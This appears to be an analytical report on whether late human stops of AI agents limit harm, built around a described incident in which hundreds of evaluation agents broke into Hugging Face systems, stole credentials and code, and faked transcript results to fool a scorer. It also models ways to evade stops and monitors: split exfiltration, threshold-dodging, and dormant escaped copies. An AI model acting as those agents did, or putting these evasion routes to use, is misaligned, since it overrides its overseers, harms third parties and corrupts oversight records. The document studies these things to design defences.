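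The agents used only part of the access they had. One noticed that a key it held could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided against doing so on ethical grounds, but kept using other stolen credentials. An agent that wanted to destroy data could have caused much more harm that night. Hugging Face could replace its credentials, but nobody could undo the copying of its source code. Neither investigation reports that agents copied a model's weights out of OpenAI.

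The first three rows of the table support the case for damage limitation. Stopping the agents even on July 11, after the break-in had begun, would have prevented most of the harm to Hugging Face. But the speed of the attack supports the objection. The agents got from one machine to several clusters in less than 13 hours, while more than eight days passed between the first leak and OpenAI's alert.

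Most of those eight days were detection lag, which suggests that the attack was slow enough for people to interrupt. Suppose an alert had reached OpenAI when an agent ran the first command at 4:07 p.m. on July 11, and staff had responded as quickly as they did on July 19. They would have begun the halt about five and a half hours later, at 9:41 p.m. That would have been too late to stop agents from taking keys to Hugging Face's code repositories, private network and messaging system, but early enough to prevent them from gaining administrator access to a cluster around midnight and downloading the source code more than a day later.

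OpenAI's new rules on alerting staff and pausing work use its current monitoring, which the company claims would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have left enough time even for a slow response. However, OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what the agents had done, and the independent investigation wasn't meant to check the company's claims. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and no one did on June 27.

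The objection fits July 19 better. The alert arrived in time, but agents still read the secrets and took over machines before the halt began.

### Why the agents attacked

About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they believed an automated scorer would read the transcripts of their work and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

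In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. About 60 were mainly motivated by it, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The agents' belief about the scorer was mistaken. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI wasn't checking the transcripts in this way, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

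Some agents falsified their own records, faking the results of actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators examined. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This seems inconsistent with the altered results in the transcripts it gave the investigators.

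Faking a record can weaken later oversight, much as disabling a monitor can. The agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scorer, not people, but a method that fools a scorer could also mislead a person who reads the same transcript.

### Whether they expected a stop

What the agents wrote is better evidence of what they expected than the order of their steps, which shows little. They needed the internet to find credentials, and access to one machine before they could spread to others. A hostile agent would have taken many of the same steps in the same order as one that simply wanted to pass its test.

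Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for attempts to evade detection. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but their reasoning about evading people was rare and weak. In the case closest to front-loading, an agent considered keeping a method off the board until it had read the data it was seeking, because other agents might rush to use the method and someone would then fix the weakness. This is a plan to act before an intervention, but it is a single remark, and the investigators were unsure how to interpret it.

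The agents did prepare for technical interruptions. Their computing environments sometimes restarted without warning, which erased their recent activity, so they recorded when this happened and saved copies of their notes on the board. One agent thought it had found a pattern and persuaded others to speed up their plans before the next wave of restarts, which didn't come when it predicted. There is no comparable case in which the agents hurried because they expected people to stop them.

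Some agents didn't recognize that humans were responding. After Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, one of the remaining agents guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another told the board that a credential no longer worked. An agent trying to evade its overseers would probably have suspected that someone had noticed.

Each agent had a limited budget for its task, and some agents recruited others that had nearly used up theirs to run experiments. These experiments might ruin the recruits' own chances but would teach the group something. In one, an agent left behind a script that would report on the scorer after the agent had finished. In another, an agent tried to force a restart and never came back, and the others warned one another not to repeat it.

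This fits the earlier calculation in which an agent with little time left accepts worse odds. It also suggests that the threat of a halt may not deter an agent that cares about what other agents achieve. But these agents knew their end was coming, rather than facing a possible intervention, and they were mainly risking their own tasks. Many also believed they had already failed because the scorer would see the flag in their transcripts, so they thought they had little to lose.

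Some agents did not fit the pattern. One with a very large budget agreed to end its run early after others pressured it. Another removed its own experiment minutes before submitting its answer because the risk to its task seemed too high.

On this evidence, the attack only partly satisfies the objection's four premises. Agents took serious steps well before people could have reacted, but the investigation does not show that they generally expected people to stop them or ordered their steps with that in mind.

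The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of the activity on the main board. They could not question the research model. There was too much material for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

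The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them. In checks against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. Errors of that size would not change the general account of the attack, but they could make two steps by different agents appear in the wrong order.

OpenAI's scope for the investigation ended on July 13, so the investigators did not examine what agents did on July 19, after the alert. According to OpenAI's table, someone cleaned up and deleted computing resources that agents had created at 5:11 p.m. that day, 26 minutes before responders began the halt. The table doesn't show who did this or why. If the agents did it because they expected responders to arrive, it would be evidence that they acted ahead of a human stop, but they might also have been tidying up after finishing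 a task.

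## What a late stop still saves against a hostile agent

The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed little sign of planning for human intervention, so the attack doesn't show how much a late stop saves against an agent that does. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, but researchers don't yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them.

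Defenders of late stops can accept that a hostile agent will try to act before the stop and still argue that it will often fail, that it may succeed only partly, and that stopping it is worthwhile for other reasons. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

### Plans that achieve nothing until they are finished

Some harmful plans are worthless to the agent until the last step, so stopping the agent at any point before then defeats the plan. An agent stealing a model's weights, for example, can't run the model with only part of them, and an agent that wants permanent control of a company's systems doesn't have it while the company can still lock it out.

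Suppose a plan takes 30 hours, and the agent runs for 10 hours on average before someone stops it, with the same chance of being stopped in each hour it is still running. The agent's chance of finishing is e^(−30/10), or about 5%. Reordering the steps wouldn't improve those odds, but the agent can change other things.

| What the agent does | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Carries out the 30-hour plan once | 5% |
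| Finds a 10-hour version of the plan | 37% |
| Spends 2 hours cutting the stopping rate to a tenth, then carries out the plan | 61% |
| Makes up to 14 independent attempts | 51% |
| Makes up to 60 independent attempts | 95% |

Agents may also improve their chances by splitting the work. If four agents each do 7.5 hours of it, and a single check stops all four at the same rate as it stopped the original agent, their chance of finishing together is about 47%. But if each of the four is as noticeable as the original agent, and operators halt them all after catching one, the chance falls back to 5%. Splitting the work therefore helps only if a group attracts less attention than the same number of separate agents would.

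Much also depends on what a stopped agent leaves behind. An agent that starts from scratch each time needs about 20 attempts on average to finish the 30-hour plan. If it can pick up where the last attempt ended, it needs only about four, because it is stopped an average of three times in 30 hours of work. Similarly, on July 19, new agents took over OpenAI's package server with a key that earlier agents had stolen and left there. Removing such material may therefore matter as much as stopping the agent quickly.

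The 10-hour average is also optimistic for many companies. Air and colleagues cite a 10-day median for detecting intrusions. At that median, if the chance of detection is the same every hour, an agent would finish the 30-hour plan unnoticed about 92% of the time.

A plan that gains the agent nothing until it is complete can still hurt other people along the way. Hugging Face lost private source code and had to replace credentials whether or not the agents learned anything useful about their scorer. Stopping an agent at hour 29 may defeat its purpose but come after most of the harm, so a late stop prevents all the harm only if none of it happens earlier in the plan.

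### What an escaped copy still needs

Once a copy of the agent has escaped, halting the original no longer helps, but people can still limit the harm by acting against the copy. The copy needs computers to run on, money or stolen access to get them, and time to do damage.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system runs independently but hasn't yet spread or set up backup infrastructure. The system still depends on particular machines that people can identify. A stop that comes too late to prevent the escape may be valuable during this window, because people who discover what the original agent did will know to start looking for the copy.

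Suppose one escaped copy does one unit of harm a day and the number of copies doubles every 10 days. When people respond, they have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others.

| Response comes on | Copies by then | Harm done so far | Chance of finding every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 8 | about 100 | 92% |
| Day 60 | 64 | about 910 | 53% |
| Day 90 | 512 | about 7,370 | under 1% |

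Responding on day 30 instead of day 90 prevents almost 99% of the harm the copies would have done by day 90, provided the searchers find them all. Waiting also makes a complete clean-up very unlikely, but an incomplete one still helps. If searchers on day 90 miss one copy and it has to start spreading again from nothing, they have still set the agent back by 90 days.

A hostile agent might prepare for the search. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which prevents a system from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes the threat. In his example, an agent hides its weights across many household devices and leaves behind a program that monitors the news and restarts the agent when the emergency measures are being relaxed. The restarted agent has information about why its first attempt failed. Gruetzemacher concedes that such a system might need too much computation and run very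 slowly.

Dormant copies do no harm while they stay dormant, so containment still gives people time. But lifting containment without removing the copies would bring the danger back to almost its earlier level. The surest remedy would be to keep some containment measures in place indefinitely or to replace the affected networks and computers. Gruetzemacher thinks people are unlikely to do either unless the damage has come close to threatening humanity's existence.

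The damage done by containment could therefore determine how much of the agent's harm people prevent. Gruetzemacher's mildest class of measures affects one data center at most. The next shuts down groups of data centers or parts of networks, and the most severe cuts off power and other critical infrastructure, which could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. He suggests using each class only when the incident's damage is roughly as large as the damage the measures would do.

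This rule works badly if authorities count only the harm already done. In the example, suppose a broad network shutdown would do 1,000 units of harm. Authorities who wait until the copies have done that much will act on about day 61, when there are about 70 copies and a roughly even chance of missing at least one. They would do better to compare the harm from the shutdown with the harm still to come. On day 30, the harm to come over the next two months already exceeded 7,000 units. Waiting for a fixed amount of damage would also let a hostile agent avoid a shutdown by keeping the damage just below that amount.

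In practice, authorities may have no threshold for an emergency response. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear point at which an AI loss of control incident should trigger one. In their report for the American research organization RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, they also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

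Diagnosing an attack also takes time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants had to work out what the attack meant before recommending a response to the president. OpenAI took days to realize that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

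The options are worst once a system has spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice:

- Nuclear explosions high above the ground would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 of them, and buildings would still shield much of the equipment inside. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack.
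- Shutting down the internet would slow the system's spread, but the network has too many alternative routes for a shutdown to be complete, and people depend on it for essential services.
- AI tools built to hunt the rogue system, or to compete with it for computing power, would do less collateral damage. But nobody knows whether they would work, and people might lose control of them as well.

Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, so prevention is most important. His conclusion applies to a system that is, or soon will be, distributed globally. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, which matter most during Gruetzemacher's short window.

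*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. But neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the power quickly. If companies refused to act voluntarily, the most realistic route would be through the courts. Even then, a power cut might not stop the system, because on-site backup generation kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost grid power.

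A fast response to an escaped copy therefore depends largely on the companies whose machines it uses. Hugging Face cut off the agents in July without waiting for a court or a regulator. A household whose devices held a dormant copy would probably not know it had anything to switch off.

### Many accidents and one hostile agent

Operators also use late stops on agents that aren't hostile. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as agents enter complex economic and technical systems. If most of these incidents are accidents, a safeguard that works well against accidents may be worth having even if it works badly against a hostile agent.

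How well a late stop performs overall depends on whether one counts incidents or harm. In the earlier harm-curve example, a stop at minute 20 averted 80% of the harm when the harm built up evenly, and about 8% when most of it came at minute 2. Suppose that 99 accidents follow the even pattern and would each cause 1 unit of harm without a stop, while one hostile agent follows the sudden pattern and would cause 1,000 units. The stop averts 80% of the harm in 99 of the 100 incidents, but only about 15% of the total harm.

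That result comes almost entirely from the assumed cost of the hostile case.

| Cost of the hostile case | Share of all harm averted | Amount averted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 79 |
| 10 | 73% | 80 |
| 100 | 44% | 87 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 161 |
| 10,000 | 9% | 895 |

If hostile agents account for a share w of all the harm that would occur without a stop, a late stop averts about 0.80 − 0.72w of the total. Making hostile agents rarer therefore has the same effect as making them less destructive. If there are 999 accidents for every hostile case, and the hostile case does 1,000 times as much harm as one accident, the stop averts about 44% of the harm. The result is almost the same with 99 accidents and a hostile case that does 100 times as much harm.

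The last column shows that when the hostile case does 1,000 units of harm, the late stop prevents about 82 units in that one case and 79 in all the accidents together. A small share of a very large harm can be more than a large share of many small ones. So even if the objection is right that late stops avert only a small share of the harm from a hostile agent, operators may be wrong to do without them.

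However, judging by the same figures, operators probably shouldn't spend most of their effort on reacting slightly faster. Moving the stop from minute 20 to minute 10 saves about 20 more units, roughly half of them in the accidents. Preventing one in ten of the hostile cases saves about 92 units on average. Stopping the agent before minute 2 would save about 900 more units in the hostile case, but might require a completely different kind of safeguard.

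Real accidents may also do their harm faster than those in the example. The PocketOS deletion wasn't hostile, yet it took only nine seconds. If half of the accidents followed the sudden pattern instead, the stop at minute 20 would avert only about 44% of the harm from accidents, so the claim that most failures are mistakes isn't enough by itself to justify late stops.

Operators often won't know whether they have just stopped an accident or a hostile system, and Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to the two. For accidents he favors circuit breakers, which cut a system off automatically and let people restore it quickly. For hostile systems he recommends measures that stay in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. He acknowledges that it is very important to tell them apart at the time of detection, but he doesn't explain how.

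A quick restart is the right response to an accident but could be disastrous after a hostile attempt. In the example where a hostile agent does 1,000 units of harm, one incident in 100 is hostile. If a restarted hostile agent would do its full harm again, restarting without an investigation risks an average of 10 units per incident. A reliable investigation would therefore be worth up to ten times the harm of a typical accident, even though 99 investigations out of 100 would find only a mistake. OpenAI's quick restart in early July, for example, soon let agents back onto the internet.

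### What a caught attempt reveals

A stop that comes too late to prevent one attempt may still prevent the next. Companies run many instances of the same model, so if one attempts something serious, the operators have a reason to halt them all.

Suppose that instances of a model would make 20 attempts to cause harm while the model is in use, and that every stop comes too late to reduce the harm from the attempt that prompted it. If operators trace half of the attempts to the model and switch off every instance the first time they do so, only two attempts take place on average, and the operators avert 90% of the harm. If they trace only one attempt in ten, about nine take place and they avert 56%.

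Halting a hostile agent after a failed attempt also makes repeated attempts much less attractive to it. With a 5% chance of success each time and no limit on the number of attempts, it would almost certainly succeed eventually. If operators trace half of its failures and halt every instance the first time they trace one, its chance of ever succeeding is less than 10%. If they trace one failure in ten, the chance is about a third.

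These figures assume that the attempts happen one after another. About 700 agents joined the July attack, and catching one wouldn't have stopped the others from attempting the same thing at the same time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, considers such cooperation the most worrying part of the attack. He fears that AI systems are better than humans at coordinating and also much faster.

Halting every instance can also take a while, as it did with OpenAI's research model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters during a visit to the US Capitol that the rogue model was permanently deactivated, according to notes reproduced in Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Switching off GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model in the attack, would also have cut off its ordinary users.

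A caught attempt could also warn people about AI systems in general, although researchers disagree about how useful such warnings are. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three independent investigators of the July attack, considers the attack a major warning and possibly the last clear one. She had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, but found hundreds working together. She thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. Later groups might cover their tracks better, and companies might play down what they find.

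80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* also calls the attack a warning shot and says it caused international concern but has not received the attention it deserves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to halt the development of the most advanced AI, expected less from such events. Their *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, August 2025), written almost a year before the attack, argues that a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that leaves people time to shut it down. Any disaster that serves as a warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, a company might decide that the system failed because it wasn't intelligent enough.

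They also doubt that people would respond well to a clear warning. They point out that dangerous research on making viruses more infectious or lethal continued largely unrestricted after the COVID pandemic, even though a laboratory accident may have caused the pandemic. In their view, AI developers are also badly placed to learn from failures. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could identify the probable causes and correct them because they understood their spacecraft. AI developers can retrain a model until it misbehaves less often, but they can't trace the behavior to a faulty part.

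The July attack supports some of this. On-call staff advised against stopping the run on June 27, and the notes from Altman's visit to the Capitol record few questions about Hugging Face. But OpenAI did change its rules on alerts and pauses, and Altman called an employee petition to slow AI development "very important". The independent investigators also learned more than Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with NASA suggests. They worked out, at least tentatively, why most of the agents had joined the attack.

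Cotra's reading and Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts are partly compatible, because the agents in July were not capable of defeating humanity. The disagreement is about whether people can use what they learn from such agents before much stronger ones exist. The lessons are most reliable when the next system resembles the one people caught. A stolen key needs replacing whichever model stole it, but evidence about one model's motives may be of little use in predicting those of a successor with different training.

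Caught attempts are also a biased sample. An agent that judges its chances well will make fewer attempts that fail, so the failures people study will come disproportionately from agents that judged badly. Operators who conclude from these failures that hostile agents are careless could be wrong about the agents with good judgment, which matter most.

### Whether the objection rules out every alarm

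Another defense of late stops is that if a hostile agent's ability to plan around them made them worthless, almost every other reactive safeguard would be worthless too. Burglar alarms, fire brigades and fraud checks all respond after something has gone wrong. A burglar who knows that the police take 15 minutes can plan to leave after ten, yet people still consider alarms worth having.

In ten minutes, the burglar can take the jewelry but not the piano, so even an alarm that never catches anyone limits what burglars can steal. A late stop similarly limits a hostile agent to steps it can finish in time.

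Other reactive safeguards, of a kind Knight Capital lacked, work because they act soon enough after a problem begins to prevent most of the damage. Gruetzemacher mentions rules that halt stock trading when prices fall rapidly, equipment that automatically disconnects parts of an electrical grid, and systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when it leaves its safe operating range.

The objection therefore applies only to safeguards slower than the decisive step. Suppose operators can halt an agent 20 minutes after its first harmful action. That is far too slow to prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS, but fast enough to interrupt the copying in Palisade's tests, which took 30 to 60 minutes. A two-hour response would be too slow for both. Cutting the response time from two hours to 20 minutes would therefore protect against this kind of copying. Cutting it to 10 minutes would add little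 unless some other decisive step took between 10 and 20 minutes.

The comparison with reactors and power grids has limits because a hostile agent, unlike them, may choose when to fail and try to disable the safety equipment. Gruetzemacher proposes that a circuit breaker should disconnect the system by default if anyone compromises the breaker. An agent that tampered with it would then trigger the stop it was trying to avoid. This protects against sabotage but not against an agent that finishes before the breaker reacts.

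Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a sufficiently capable system will always finish before anyone can stop it, or will act without anyone noticing. If they are right, every reactive safeguard fails against such a system. But their argument depends on the system being far more capable than its overseers. The agents in July needed hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. Operators can stop agents like those in time by reacting sooner or by making the decisive step take longer.

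## Making decisive steps slower than the stop

A hostile agent may be unable to take its most harmful step before anyone stops it if every such step takes longer than stopping the agent. This approach accepts that the agent expects to be stopped and would act first, and tries to limit what it can do in the time it has. Numbers in the examples are invented unless a source is named.

Let D be the detection lag, K the halting lag, and d the shortest time in which the agent could complete any decisive step, counted from when it begins the step. Operators then need

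d > D + K.

This condition is demanding because it applies to any decisive step. If operators slow the copying of weights from two hours to a week but the agent can disable a monitor in one minute, the condition fails. Without the monitor, the detection lag for the copying might grow from half an hour to ten days, long enough for the agent to finish the week-long copy. Monitors therefore need protection first, because whether the other steps are slow enough depends on how quickly monitors detect them.

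Lags also vary from one incident to the next, so it isn't enough to compare the average lag with the average length of the step. Suppose the stop takes 20 minutes on average and, until it comes, is equally likely to come in any given minute. An agent would finish a 20-minute step before the stop 37% of the time. To cut that to 1%, the step would have to take 92 minutes. If one attempt in 20 is never noticed, slowing the step can't bring the agent's chance of success below 5%.

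Slowing an agent's decisive step has an advantage over threatening to shut the agent down more often. In the earlier model, a higher risk of shutdown for compliant agents could provoke an attempt. Slowing the decisive step makes an attempt less likely to succeed and leaves a compliant agent no worse off, provided the delay doesn't also hinder its ordinary goals.

### Limits on outgoing data

The weights of a large model are a good candidate for this approach because they take up so much space. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table shows the highest outgoing rate at which copying one terabyte would still take as long as the stop.

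| Detection and halting together | Highest outgoing rate |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.2 gigabits per second |
| 5.5 hours | 400 megabits per second |
| 1 day | 93 megabits per second |
| 8 days | 12 megabits per second |

About eight days passed between the first leak from Hugging Face on July 11 and OpenAI's alert on July 19, and responders then took about five and a half hours to begin the halt. An operator who cut the total from eight days to one hour could allow 192 times as much traffic with the same protection, so faster detection makes the traffic limit much less restrictive.

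Anthropic adopted this idea in May 2025, when it announced the stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. They included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held its model weights. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected to lower them enough to make it very difficult for an attacker to copy out the weights before anyone noticed.

After the July attack, OpenAI said it was focusing instead on restricting outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations and barring high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly. Independent firewalls are meant to keep working if an agent takes over a machine, and other tools look for unusually large transfers. The plan gives no maximum rate, so outsiders cannot compare it with the figures in the table.

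A strict bandwidth limit also slows legitimate work. A connection of 12 megabits per second can carry roughly three novels of plain text every second, which would be enough for many agents that only write. But an engineer moving a 500-gigabyte dataset through the same connection would wait almost four days. Operators can give such transfers a separate route, though they then have to keep agents off it.

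The limit also has to be set for the smallest model worth stealing. The 119-gigabyte model in Palisade's tests would take about 22 hours to copy over a 12-megabit-per-second connection. If an agent could compress a one-terabyte model to a quarter of its size, the limit would have to be a quarter as high to delay the theft as long.

Agents can get around a per-agent limit by splitting the transfer. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July. If each could send one megabit per second, together they could send a terabyte in under two hours. The limit has to cover the total data leaving the system, by every route. On July 9, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one agent from connecting to the internet, and the agent then got out through the package server.

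Even a perfect limit on data transfer protects only large files. A password or signing key is so small that an agent can send it in a fraction of a second over almost any connection. Credentials helped the agents in July more than any large file did, so data limits alone would not have prevented the attack.

### Approval before irreversible actions

An approval rule makes an agent wait until a person, or another system, agrees to an action. This is far more useful than a fast stop for something like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. Nobody can intervene that quickly, but a person who has to approve the deletion can take as long as they like. The rule must be part of the system that carries out the action, because an agent can ignore an instruction. Replit's agent was told not to change anything and deleted the database anyway.

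OpenAI offers a version of this in Codex, its coding agent. A second model reviews actions that need elevated permissions before they run, and either blocks a risky one or asks the user to confirm it. The agents in the July attack ran without this review, but in preliminary experiments OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested from the attack.

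The protection from a reviewer that catches most dangerous actions depends on how many of them the agent needs to get through. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions, each independently. An agent that needs to get five past the reviewer succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, while an agent that needs only one succeeds 10% of the time. If refusals have no consequences and the second agent can try 20 different actions, its chance rises to 88%. Refusals therefore need to count as evidence against the agent, and one or two serious ones need to trigger a halt.

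Two models may also share blind spots, in which case the catches aren't independent. OpenAI tested its reviewer on actions the agents took in July, when they had no reviewer to get past. A hostile agent that knew about the reviewer would choose different actions.

Human approvers also have little experience of what a dangerous request looks like and good reason to hurry. Someone who handles 200 requests a day, one in 10,000 of them dangerous, will meet a dangerous one about every 50 working days, and approving will be the right answer every time in between. At 30 seconds each, the requests take up 100 minutes of the day.

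Operators can reduce the load by requiring approval only for actions on a list, but a shorter list leaves out more irreversible actions. Deleting a database or transferring a large sum is easy to think of, but few people would have listed leaving a note on a package server, which is how the agents in July passed stolen credentials to one another. Blocking everything except a list of permitted actions avoids this problem, but it makes the agent less useful whenever a task takes an unexpected turn.

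An agent can also stay below a threshold. If transfers over $1,000 need approval, an agent can make 100 transfers of $900 and move $90,000 without asking anyone. A daily limit on the total prevents this, but it also interrupts businesses that make many small payments. Harm that comes from a combination of different actions is harder to limit, because each action may look harmless to the person who approves it.

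### Waiting periods and recoverable deletion

A waiting period delays an action without requiring anyone to approve it, so people can deal with only the requests that worry them. In principle, it satisfies the speed condition if it lasts longer than the two lags combined, but it helps only if something reveals the problem before it ends. If operators have a 1% chance per hour of noticing a hostile agent, a one-day wait gives them a 21% chance of catching it before the action takes effect, and a one-week wait gives them an 82% chance.

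Announcing a pending action can help more than lengthening the wait. If a database's owner reads messages every day and gets one saying that an agent will delete the database in 48 hours, that should be enough time to stop it. The announcement has to reach someone the agent can't impersonate, and that person has to care. Sending a warning is easier than getting someone to read it, as Knight Capital's 97 unread e-mails show.

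A hostile agent may lose very little by waiting. It can submit its request early, do honest work during the waiting period, and time the request so that the final hours fall on a holiday weekend. The system must also cancel pending actions when operators halt the agent. Otherwise, a deletion scheduled on Monday could still happen on Wednesday, after everyone believes the agent has stopped.

Developers have begun to use waiting periods for whole models. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in late November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. The wait gives people time to examine the model before they rely on it, but doesn't slow anything the model does afterward.

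Recoverable deletion lets the agent act immediately but keeps what it removed. A "deleted" file goes to storage that the agent can't reach and stays there for a set time, so the deletion is no longer decisive, however fast it is. The storage has to keep the file for longer than it takes people to notice the loss. OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for eight days in July. If an agent's deletions went unnoticed for that long, a seven-day retention period would be too short to recover the files.

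Under a 30-day rule, a company that replaces one terabyte of data every day would have to store an extra 30 terabytes. The rule also conflicts with privacy, because people who ask a company to erase their data usually want it gone, and a second copy could also be stolen.

Damage can build up slowly for longer than backups are kept. If an agent introduces small errors into a company's records for two months and the company keeps copies for only 30 days, every copy will contain errors, and nobody will be able to say which entries are correct. Restoring a backup also can't bring back information that has already left, such as Hugging Face's source code.

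### Stops outside the agent's reach

Operators can also shorten the two lags and keep the agent from lengthening them. An agent could disable a stop mechanism that runs on the same machine and uses credentials the agent can read. In July, the agents could read credentials even for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A power supply, network switch or cloud account under separate control is harder for an agent to interfere with.

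Protecting the stop mechanism from the agent doesn't ensure that a person will use it. Perez describes an accident at a Boston-area subway station in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The hazard was visible, the button worked, and anyone was allowed to press it, but none of these conditions usually holds for an AI agent.

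OpenAI's new rules are meant to remove some of the hesitation. Its monitors examine the agents' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something concerning. The most severe alerts page the responsible teams at any hour. If those teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

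The new rule would reverse the burden of proof by making uncertainty alone a reason to pause. On June 27, on-call staff looked at an alert and advised that the run could continue. If the rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 p.m. on July 19, the pause would have been due by about 12:33 p.m., more than two hours before agents were reading the 956 secrets.

The rule does not guarantee a pause within an hour, though. The half hour for notification is a goal, and it starts only after a monitor has found something. Staff still decide whether to pause. OpenAI says it is working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page, and on tools to halt every evaluation of a given type across the company. Such tools might have shortened the ten days it took to find and shut down the last related checkpoint in July.

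Even if everything works, a stop that takes around an hour can interrupt a large transfer over a restricted connection, but it may come too late for the replications in Palisade's tests, which took 30 to 60 minutes. It cannot prevent a quick deletion. OpenAI's rule therefore needs the other measures to cover steps that take less than an hour.

Companies that use agents rather than develop them can issue credentials that expire after a set time. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends this in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". A one-hour credential would cut off the 2.2-hour transfer of a terabyte even if nobody noticed it. But this works only if the agent can't resume the transfer later, renew the credential or issue itself a new one. In July, agents created 22 administrator accounts of their own.

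An agent with expiring credentials also knows when its access will end. In the earlier calculations, an agent with a known end date accepted worse odds than one that expected to keep running. Expiring credentials are therefore safest when no single credential lasts long enough for the agent to take a decisive step.

Stopping an agent can cause harm if people depend on it. IT Brew notes that a shutdown could disrupt critical services and that a company and its software vendor may disagree about who is allowed to order one. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, suggests dividing agents into small groups, so that operators can revoke one group's access while the others continue. Responding to a false alarm would then do less harm, which should make people more willing to act on an uncertain warning.

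Operators that can't divide their users this way may have to cut off all of them. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez writes that Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to an Axios report he cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply. The halt was quick by the standards of the July attack, but every legitimate user lost the models for more than two weeks, and full access didn't return until July 1.

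### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Stops of any kind are uncommon in the public record. Perez's study of the AI Incident Database found no stop in 972 of 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, after removing 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classified each incident independently.

Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off a system in 34. A literal kill switch, meaning a technical cut-off inside the system, worked in real time in 32 cases, the fewest of any kind.

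Perez also asked what could have stopped the other systems. In 340 of the 972 cases, someone had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but somebody would first have had to create the missing legal authority or technology. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these cases and technology in 126. The balance changes sharply with the system's autonomy:

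| Type of system | Share of incidents with a stop | Where a stop was possible but absent, share lacking the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 18% | 13% |
| Assists a human decision | 23% | 42% |
| Agent | 32% | 86% |

For agents, then, the usual problem is that nobody has built the means to stop them, and the measures above address this kind of gap. But the last figure rests on only 35 incidents. Of the 30 that lacked the technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and 6 involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about agents that break into servers. Perez found only two cases in the whole collection in which a system resisted a stop: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it.

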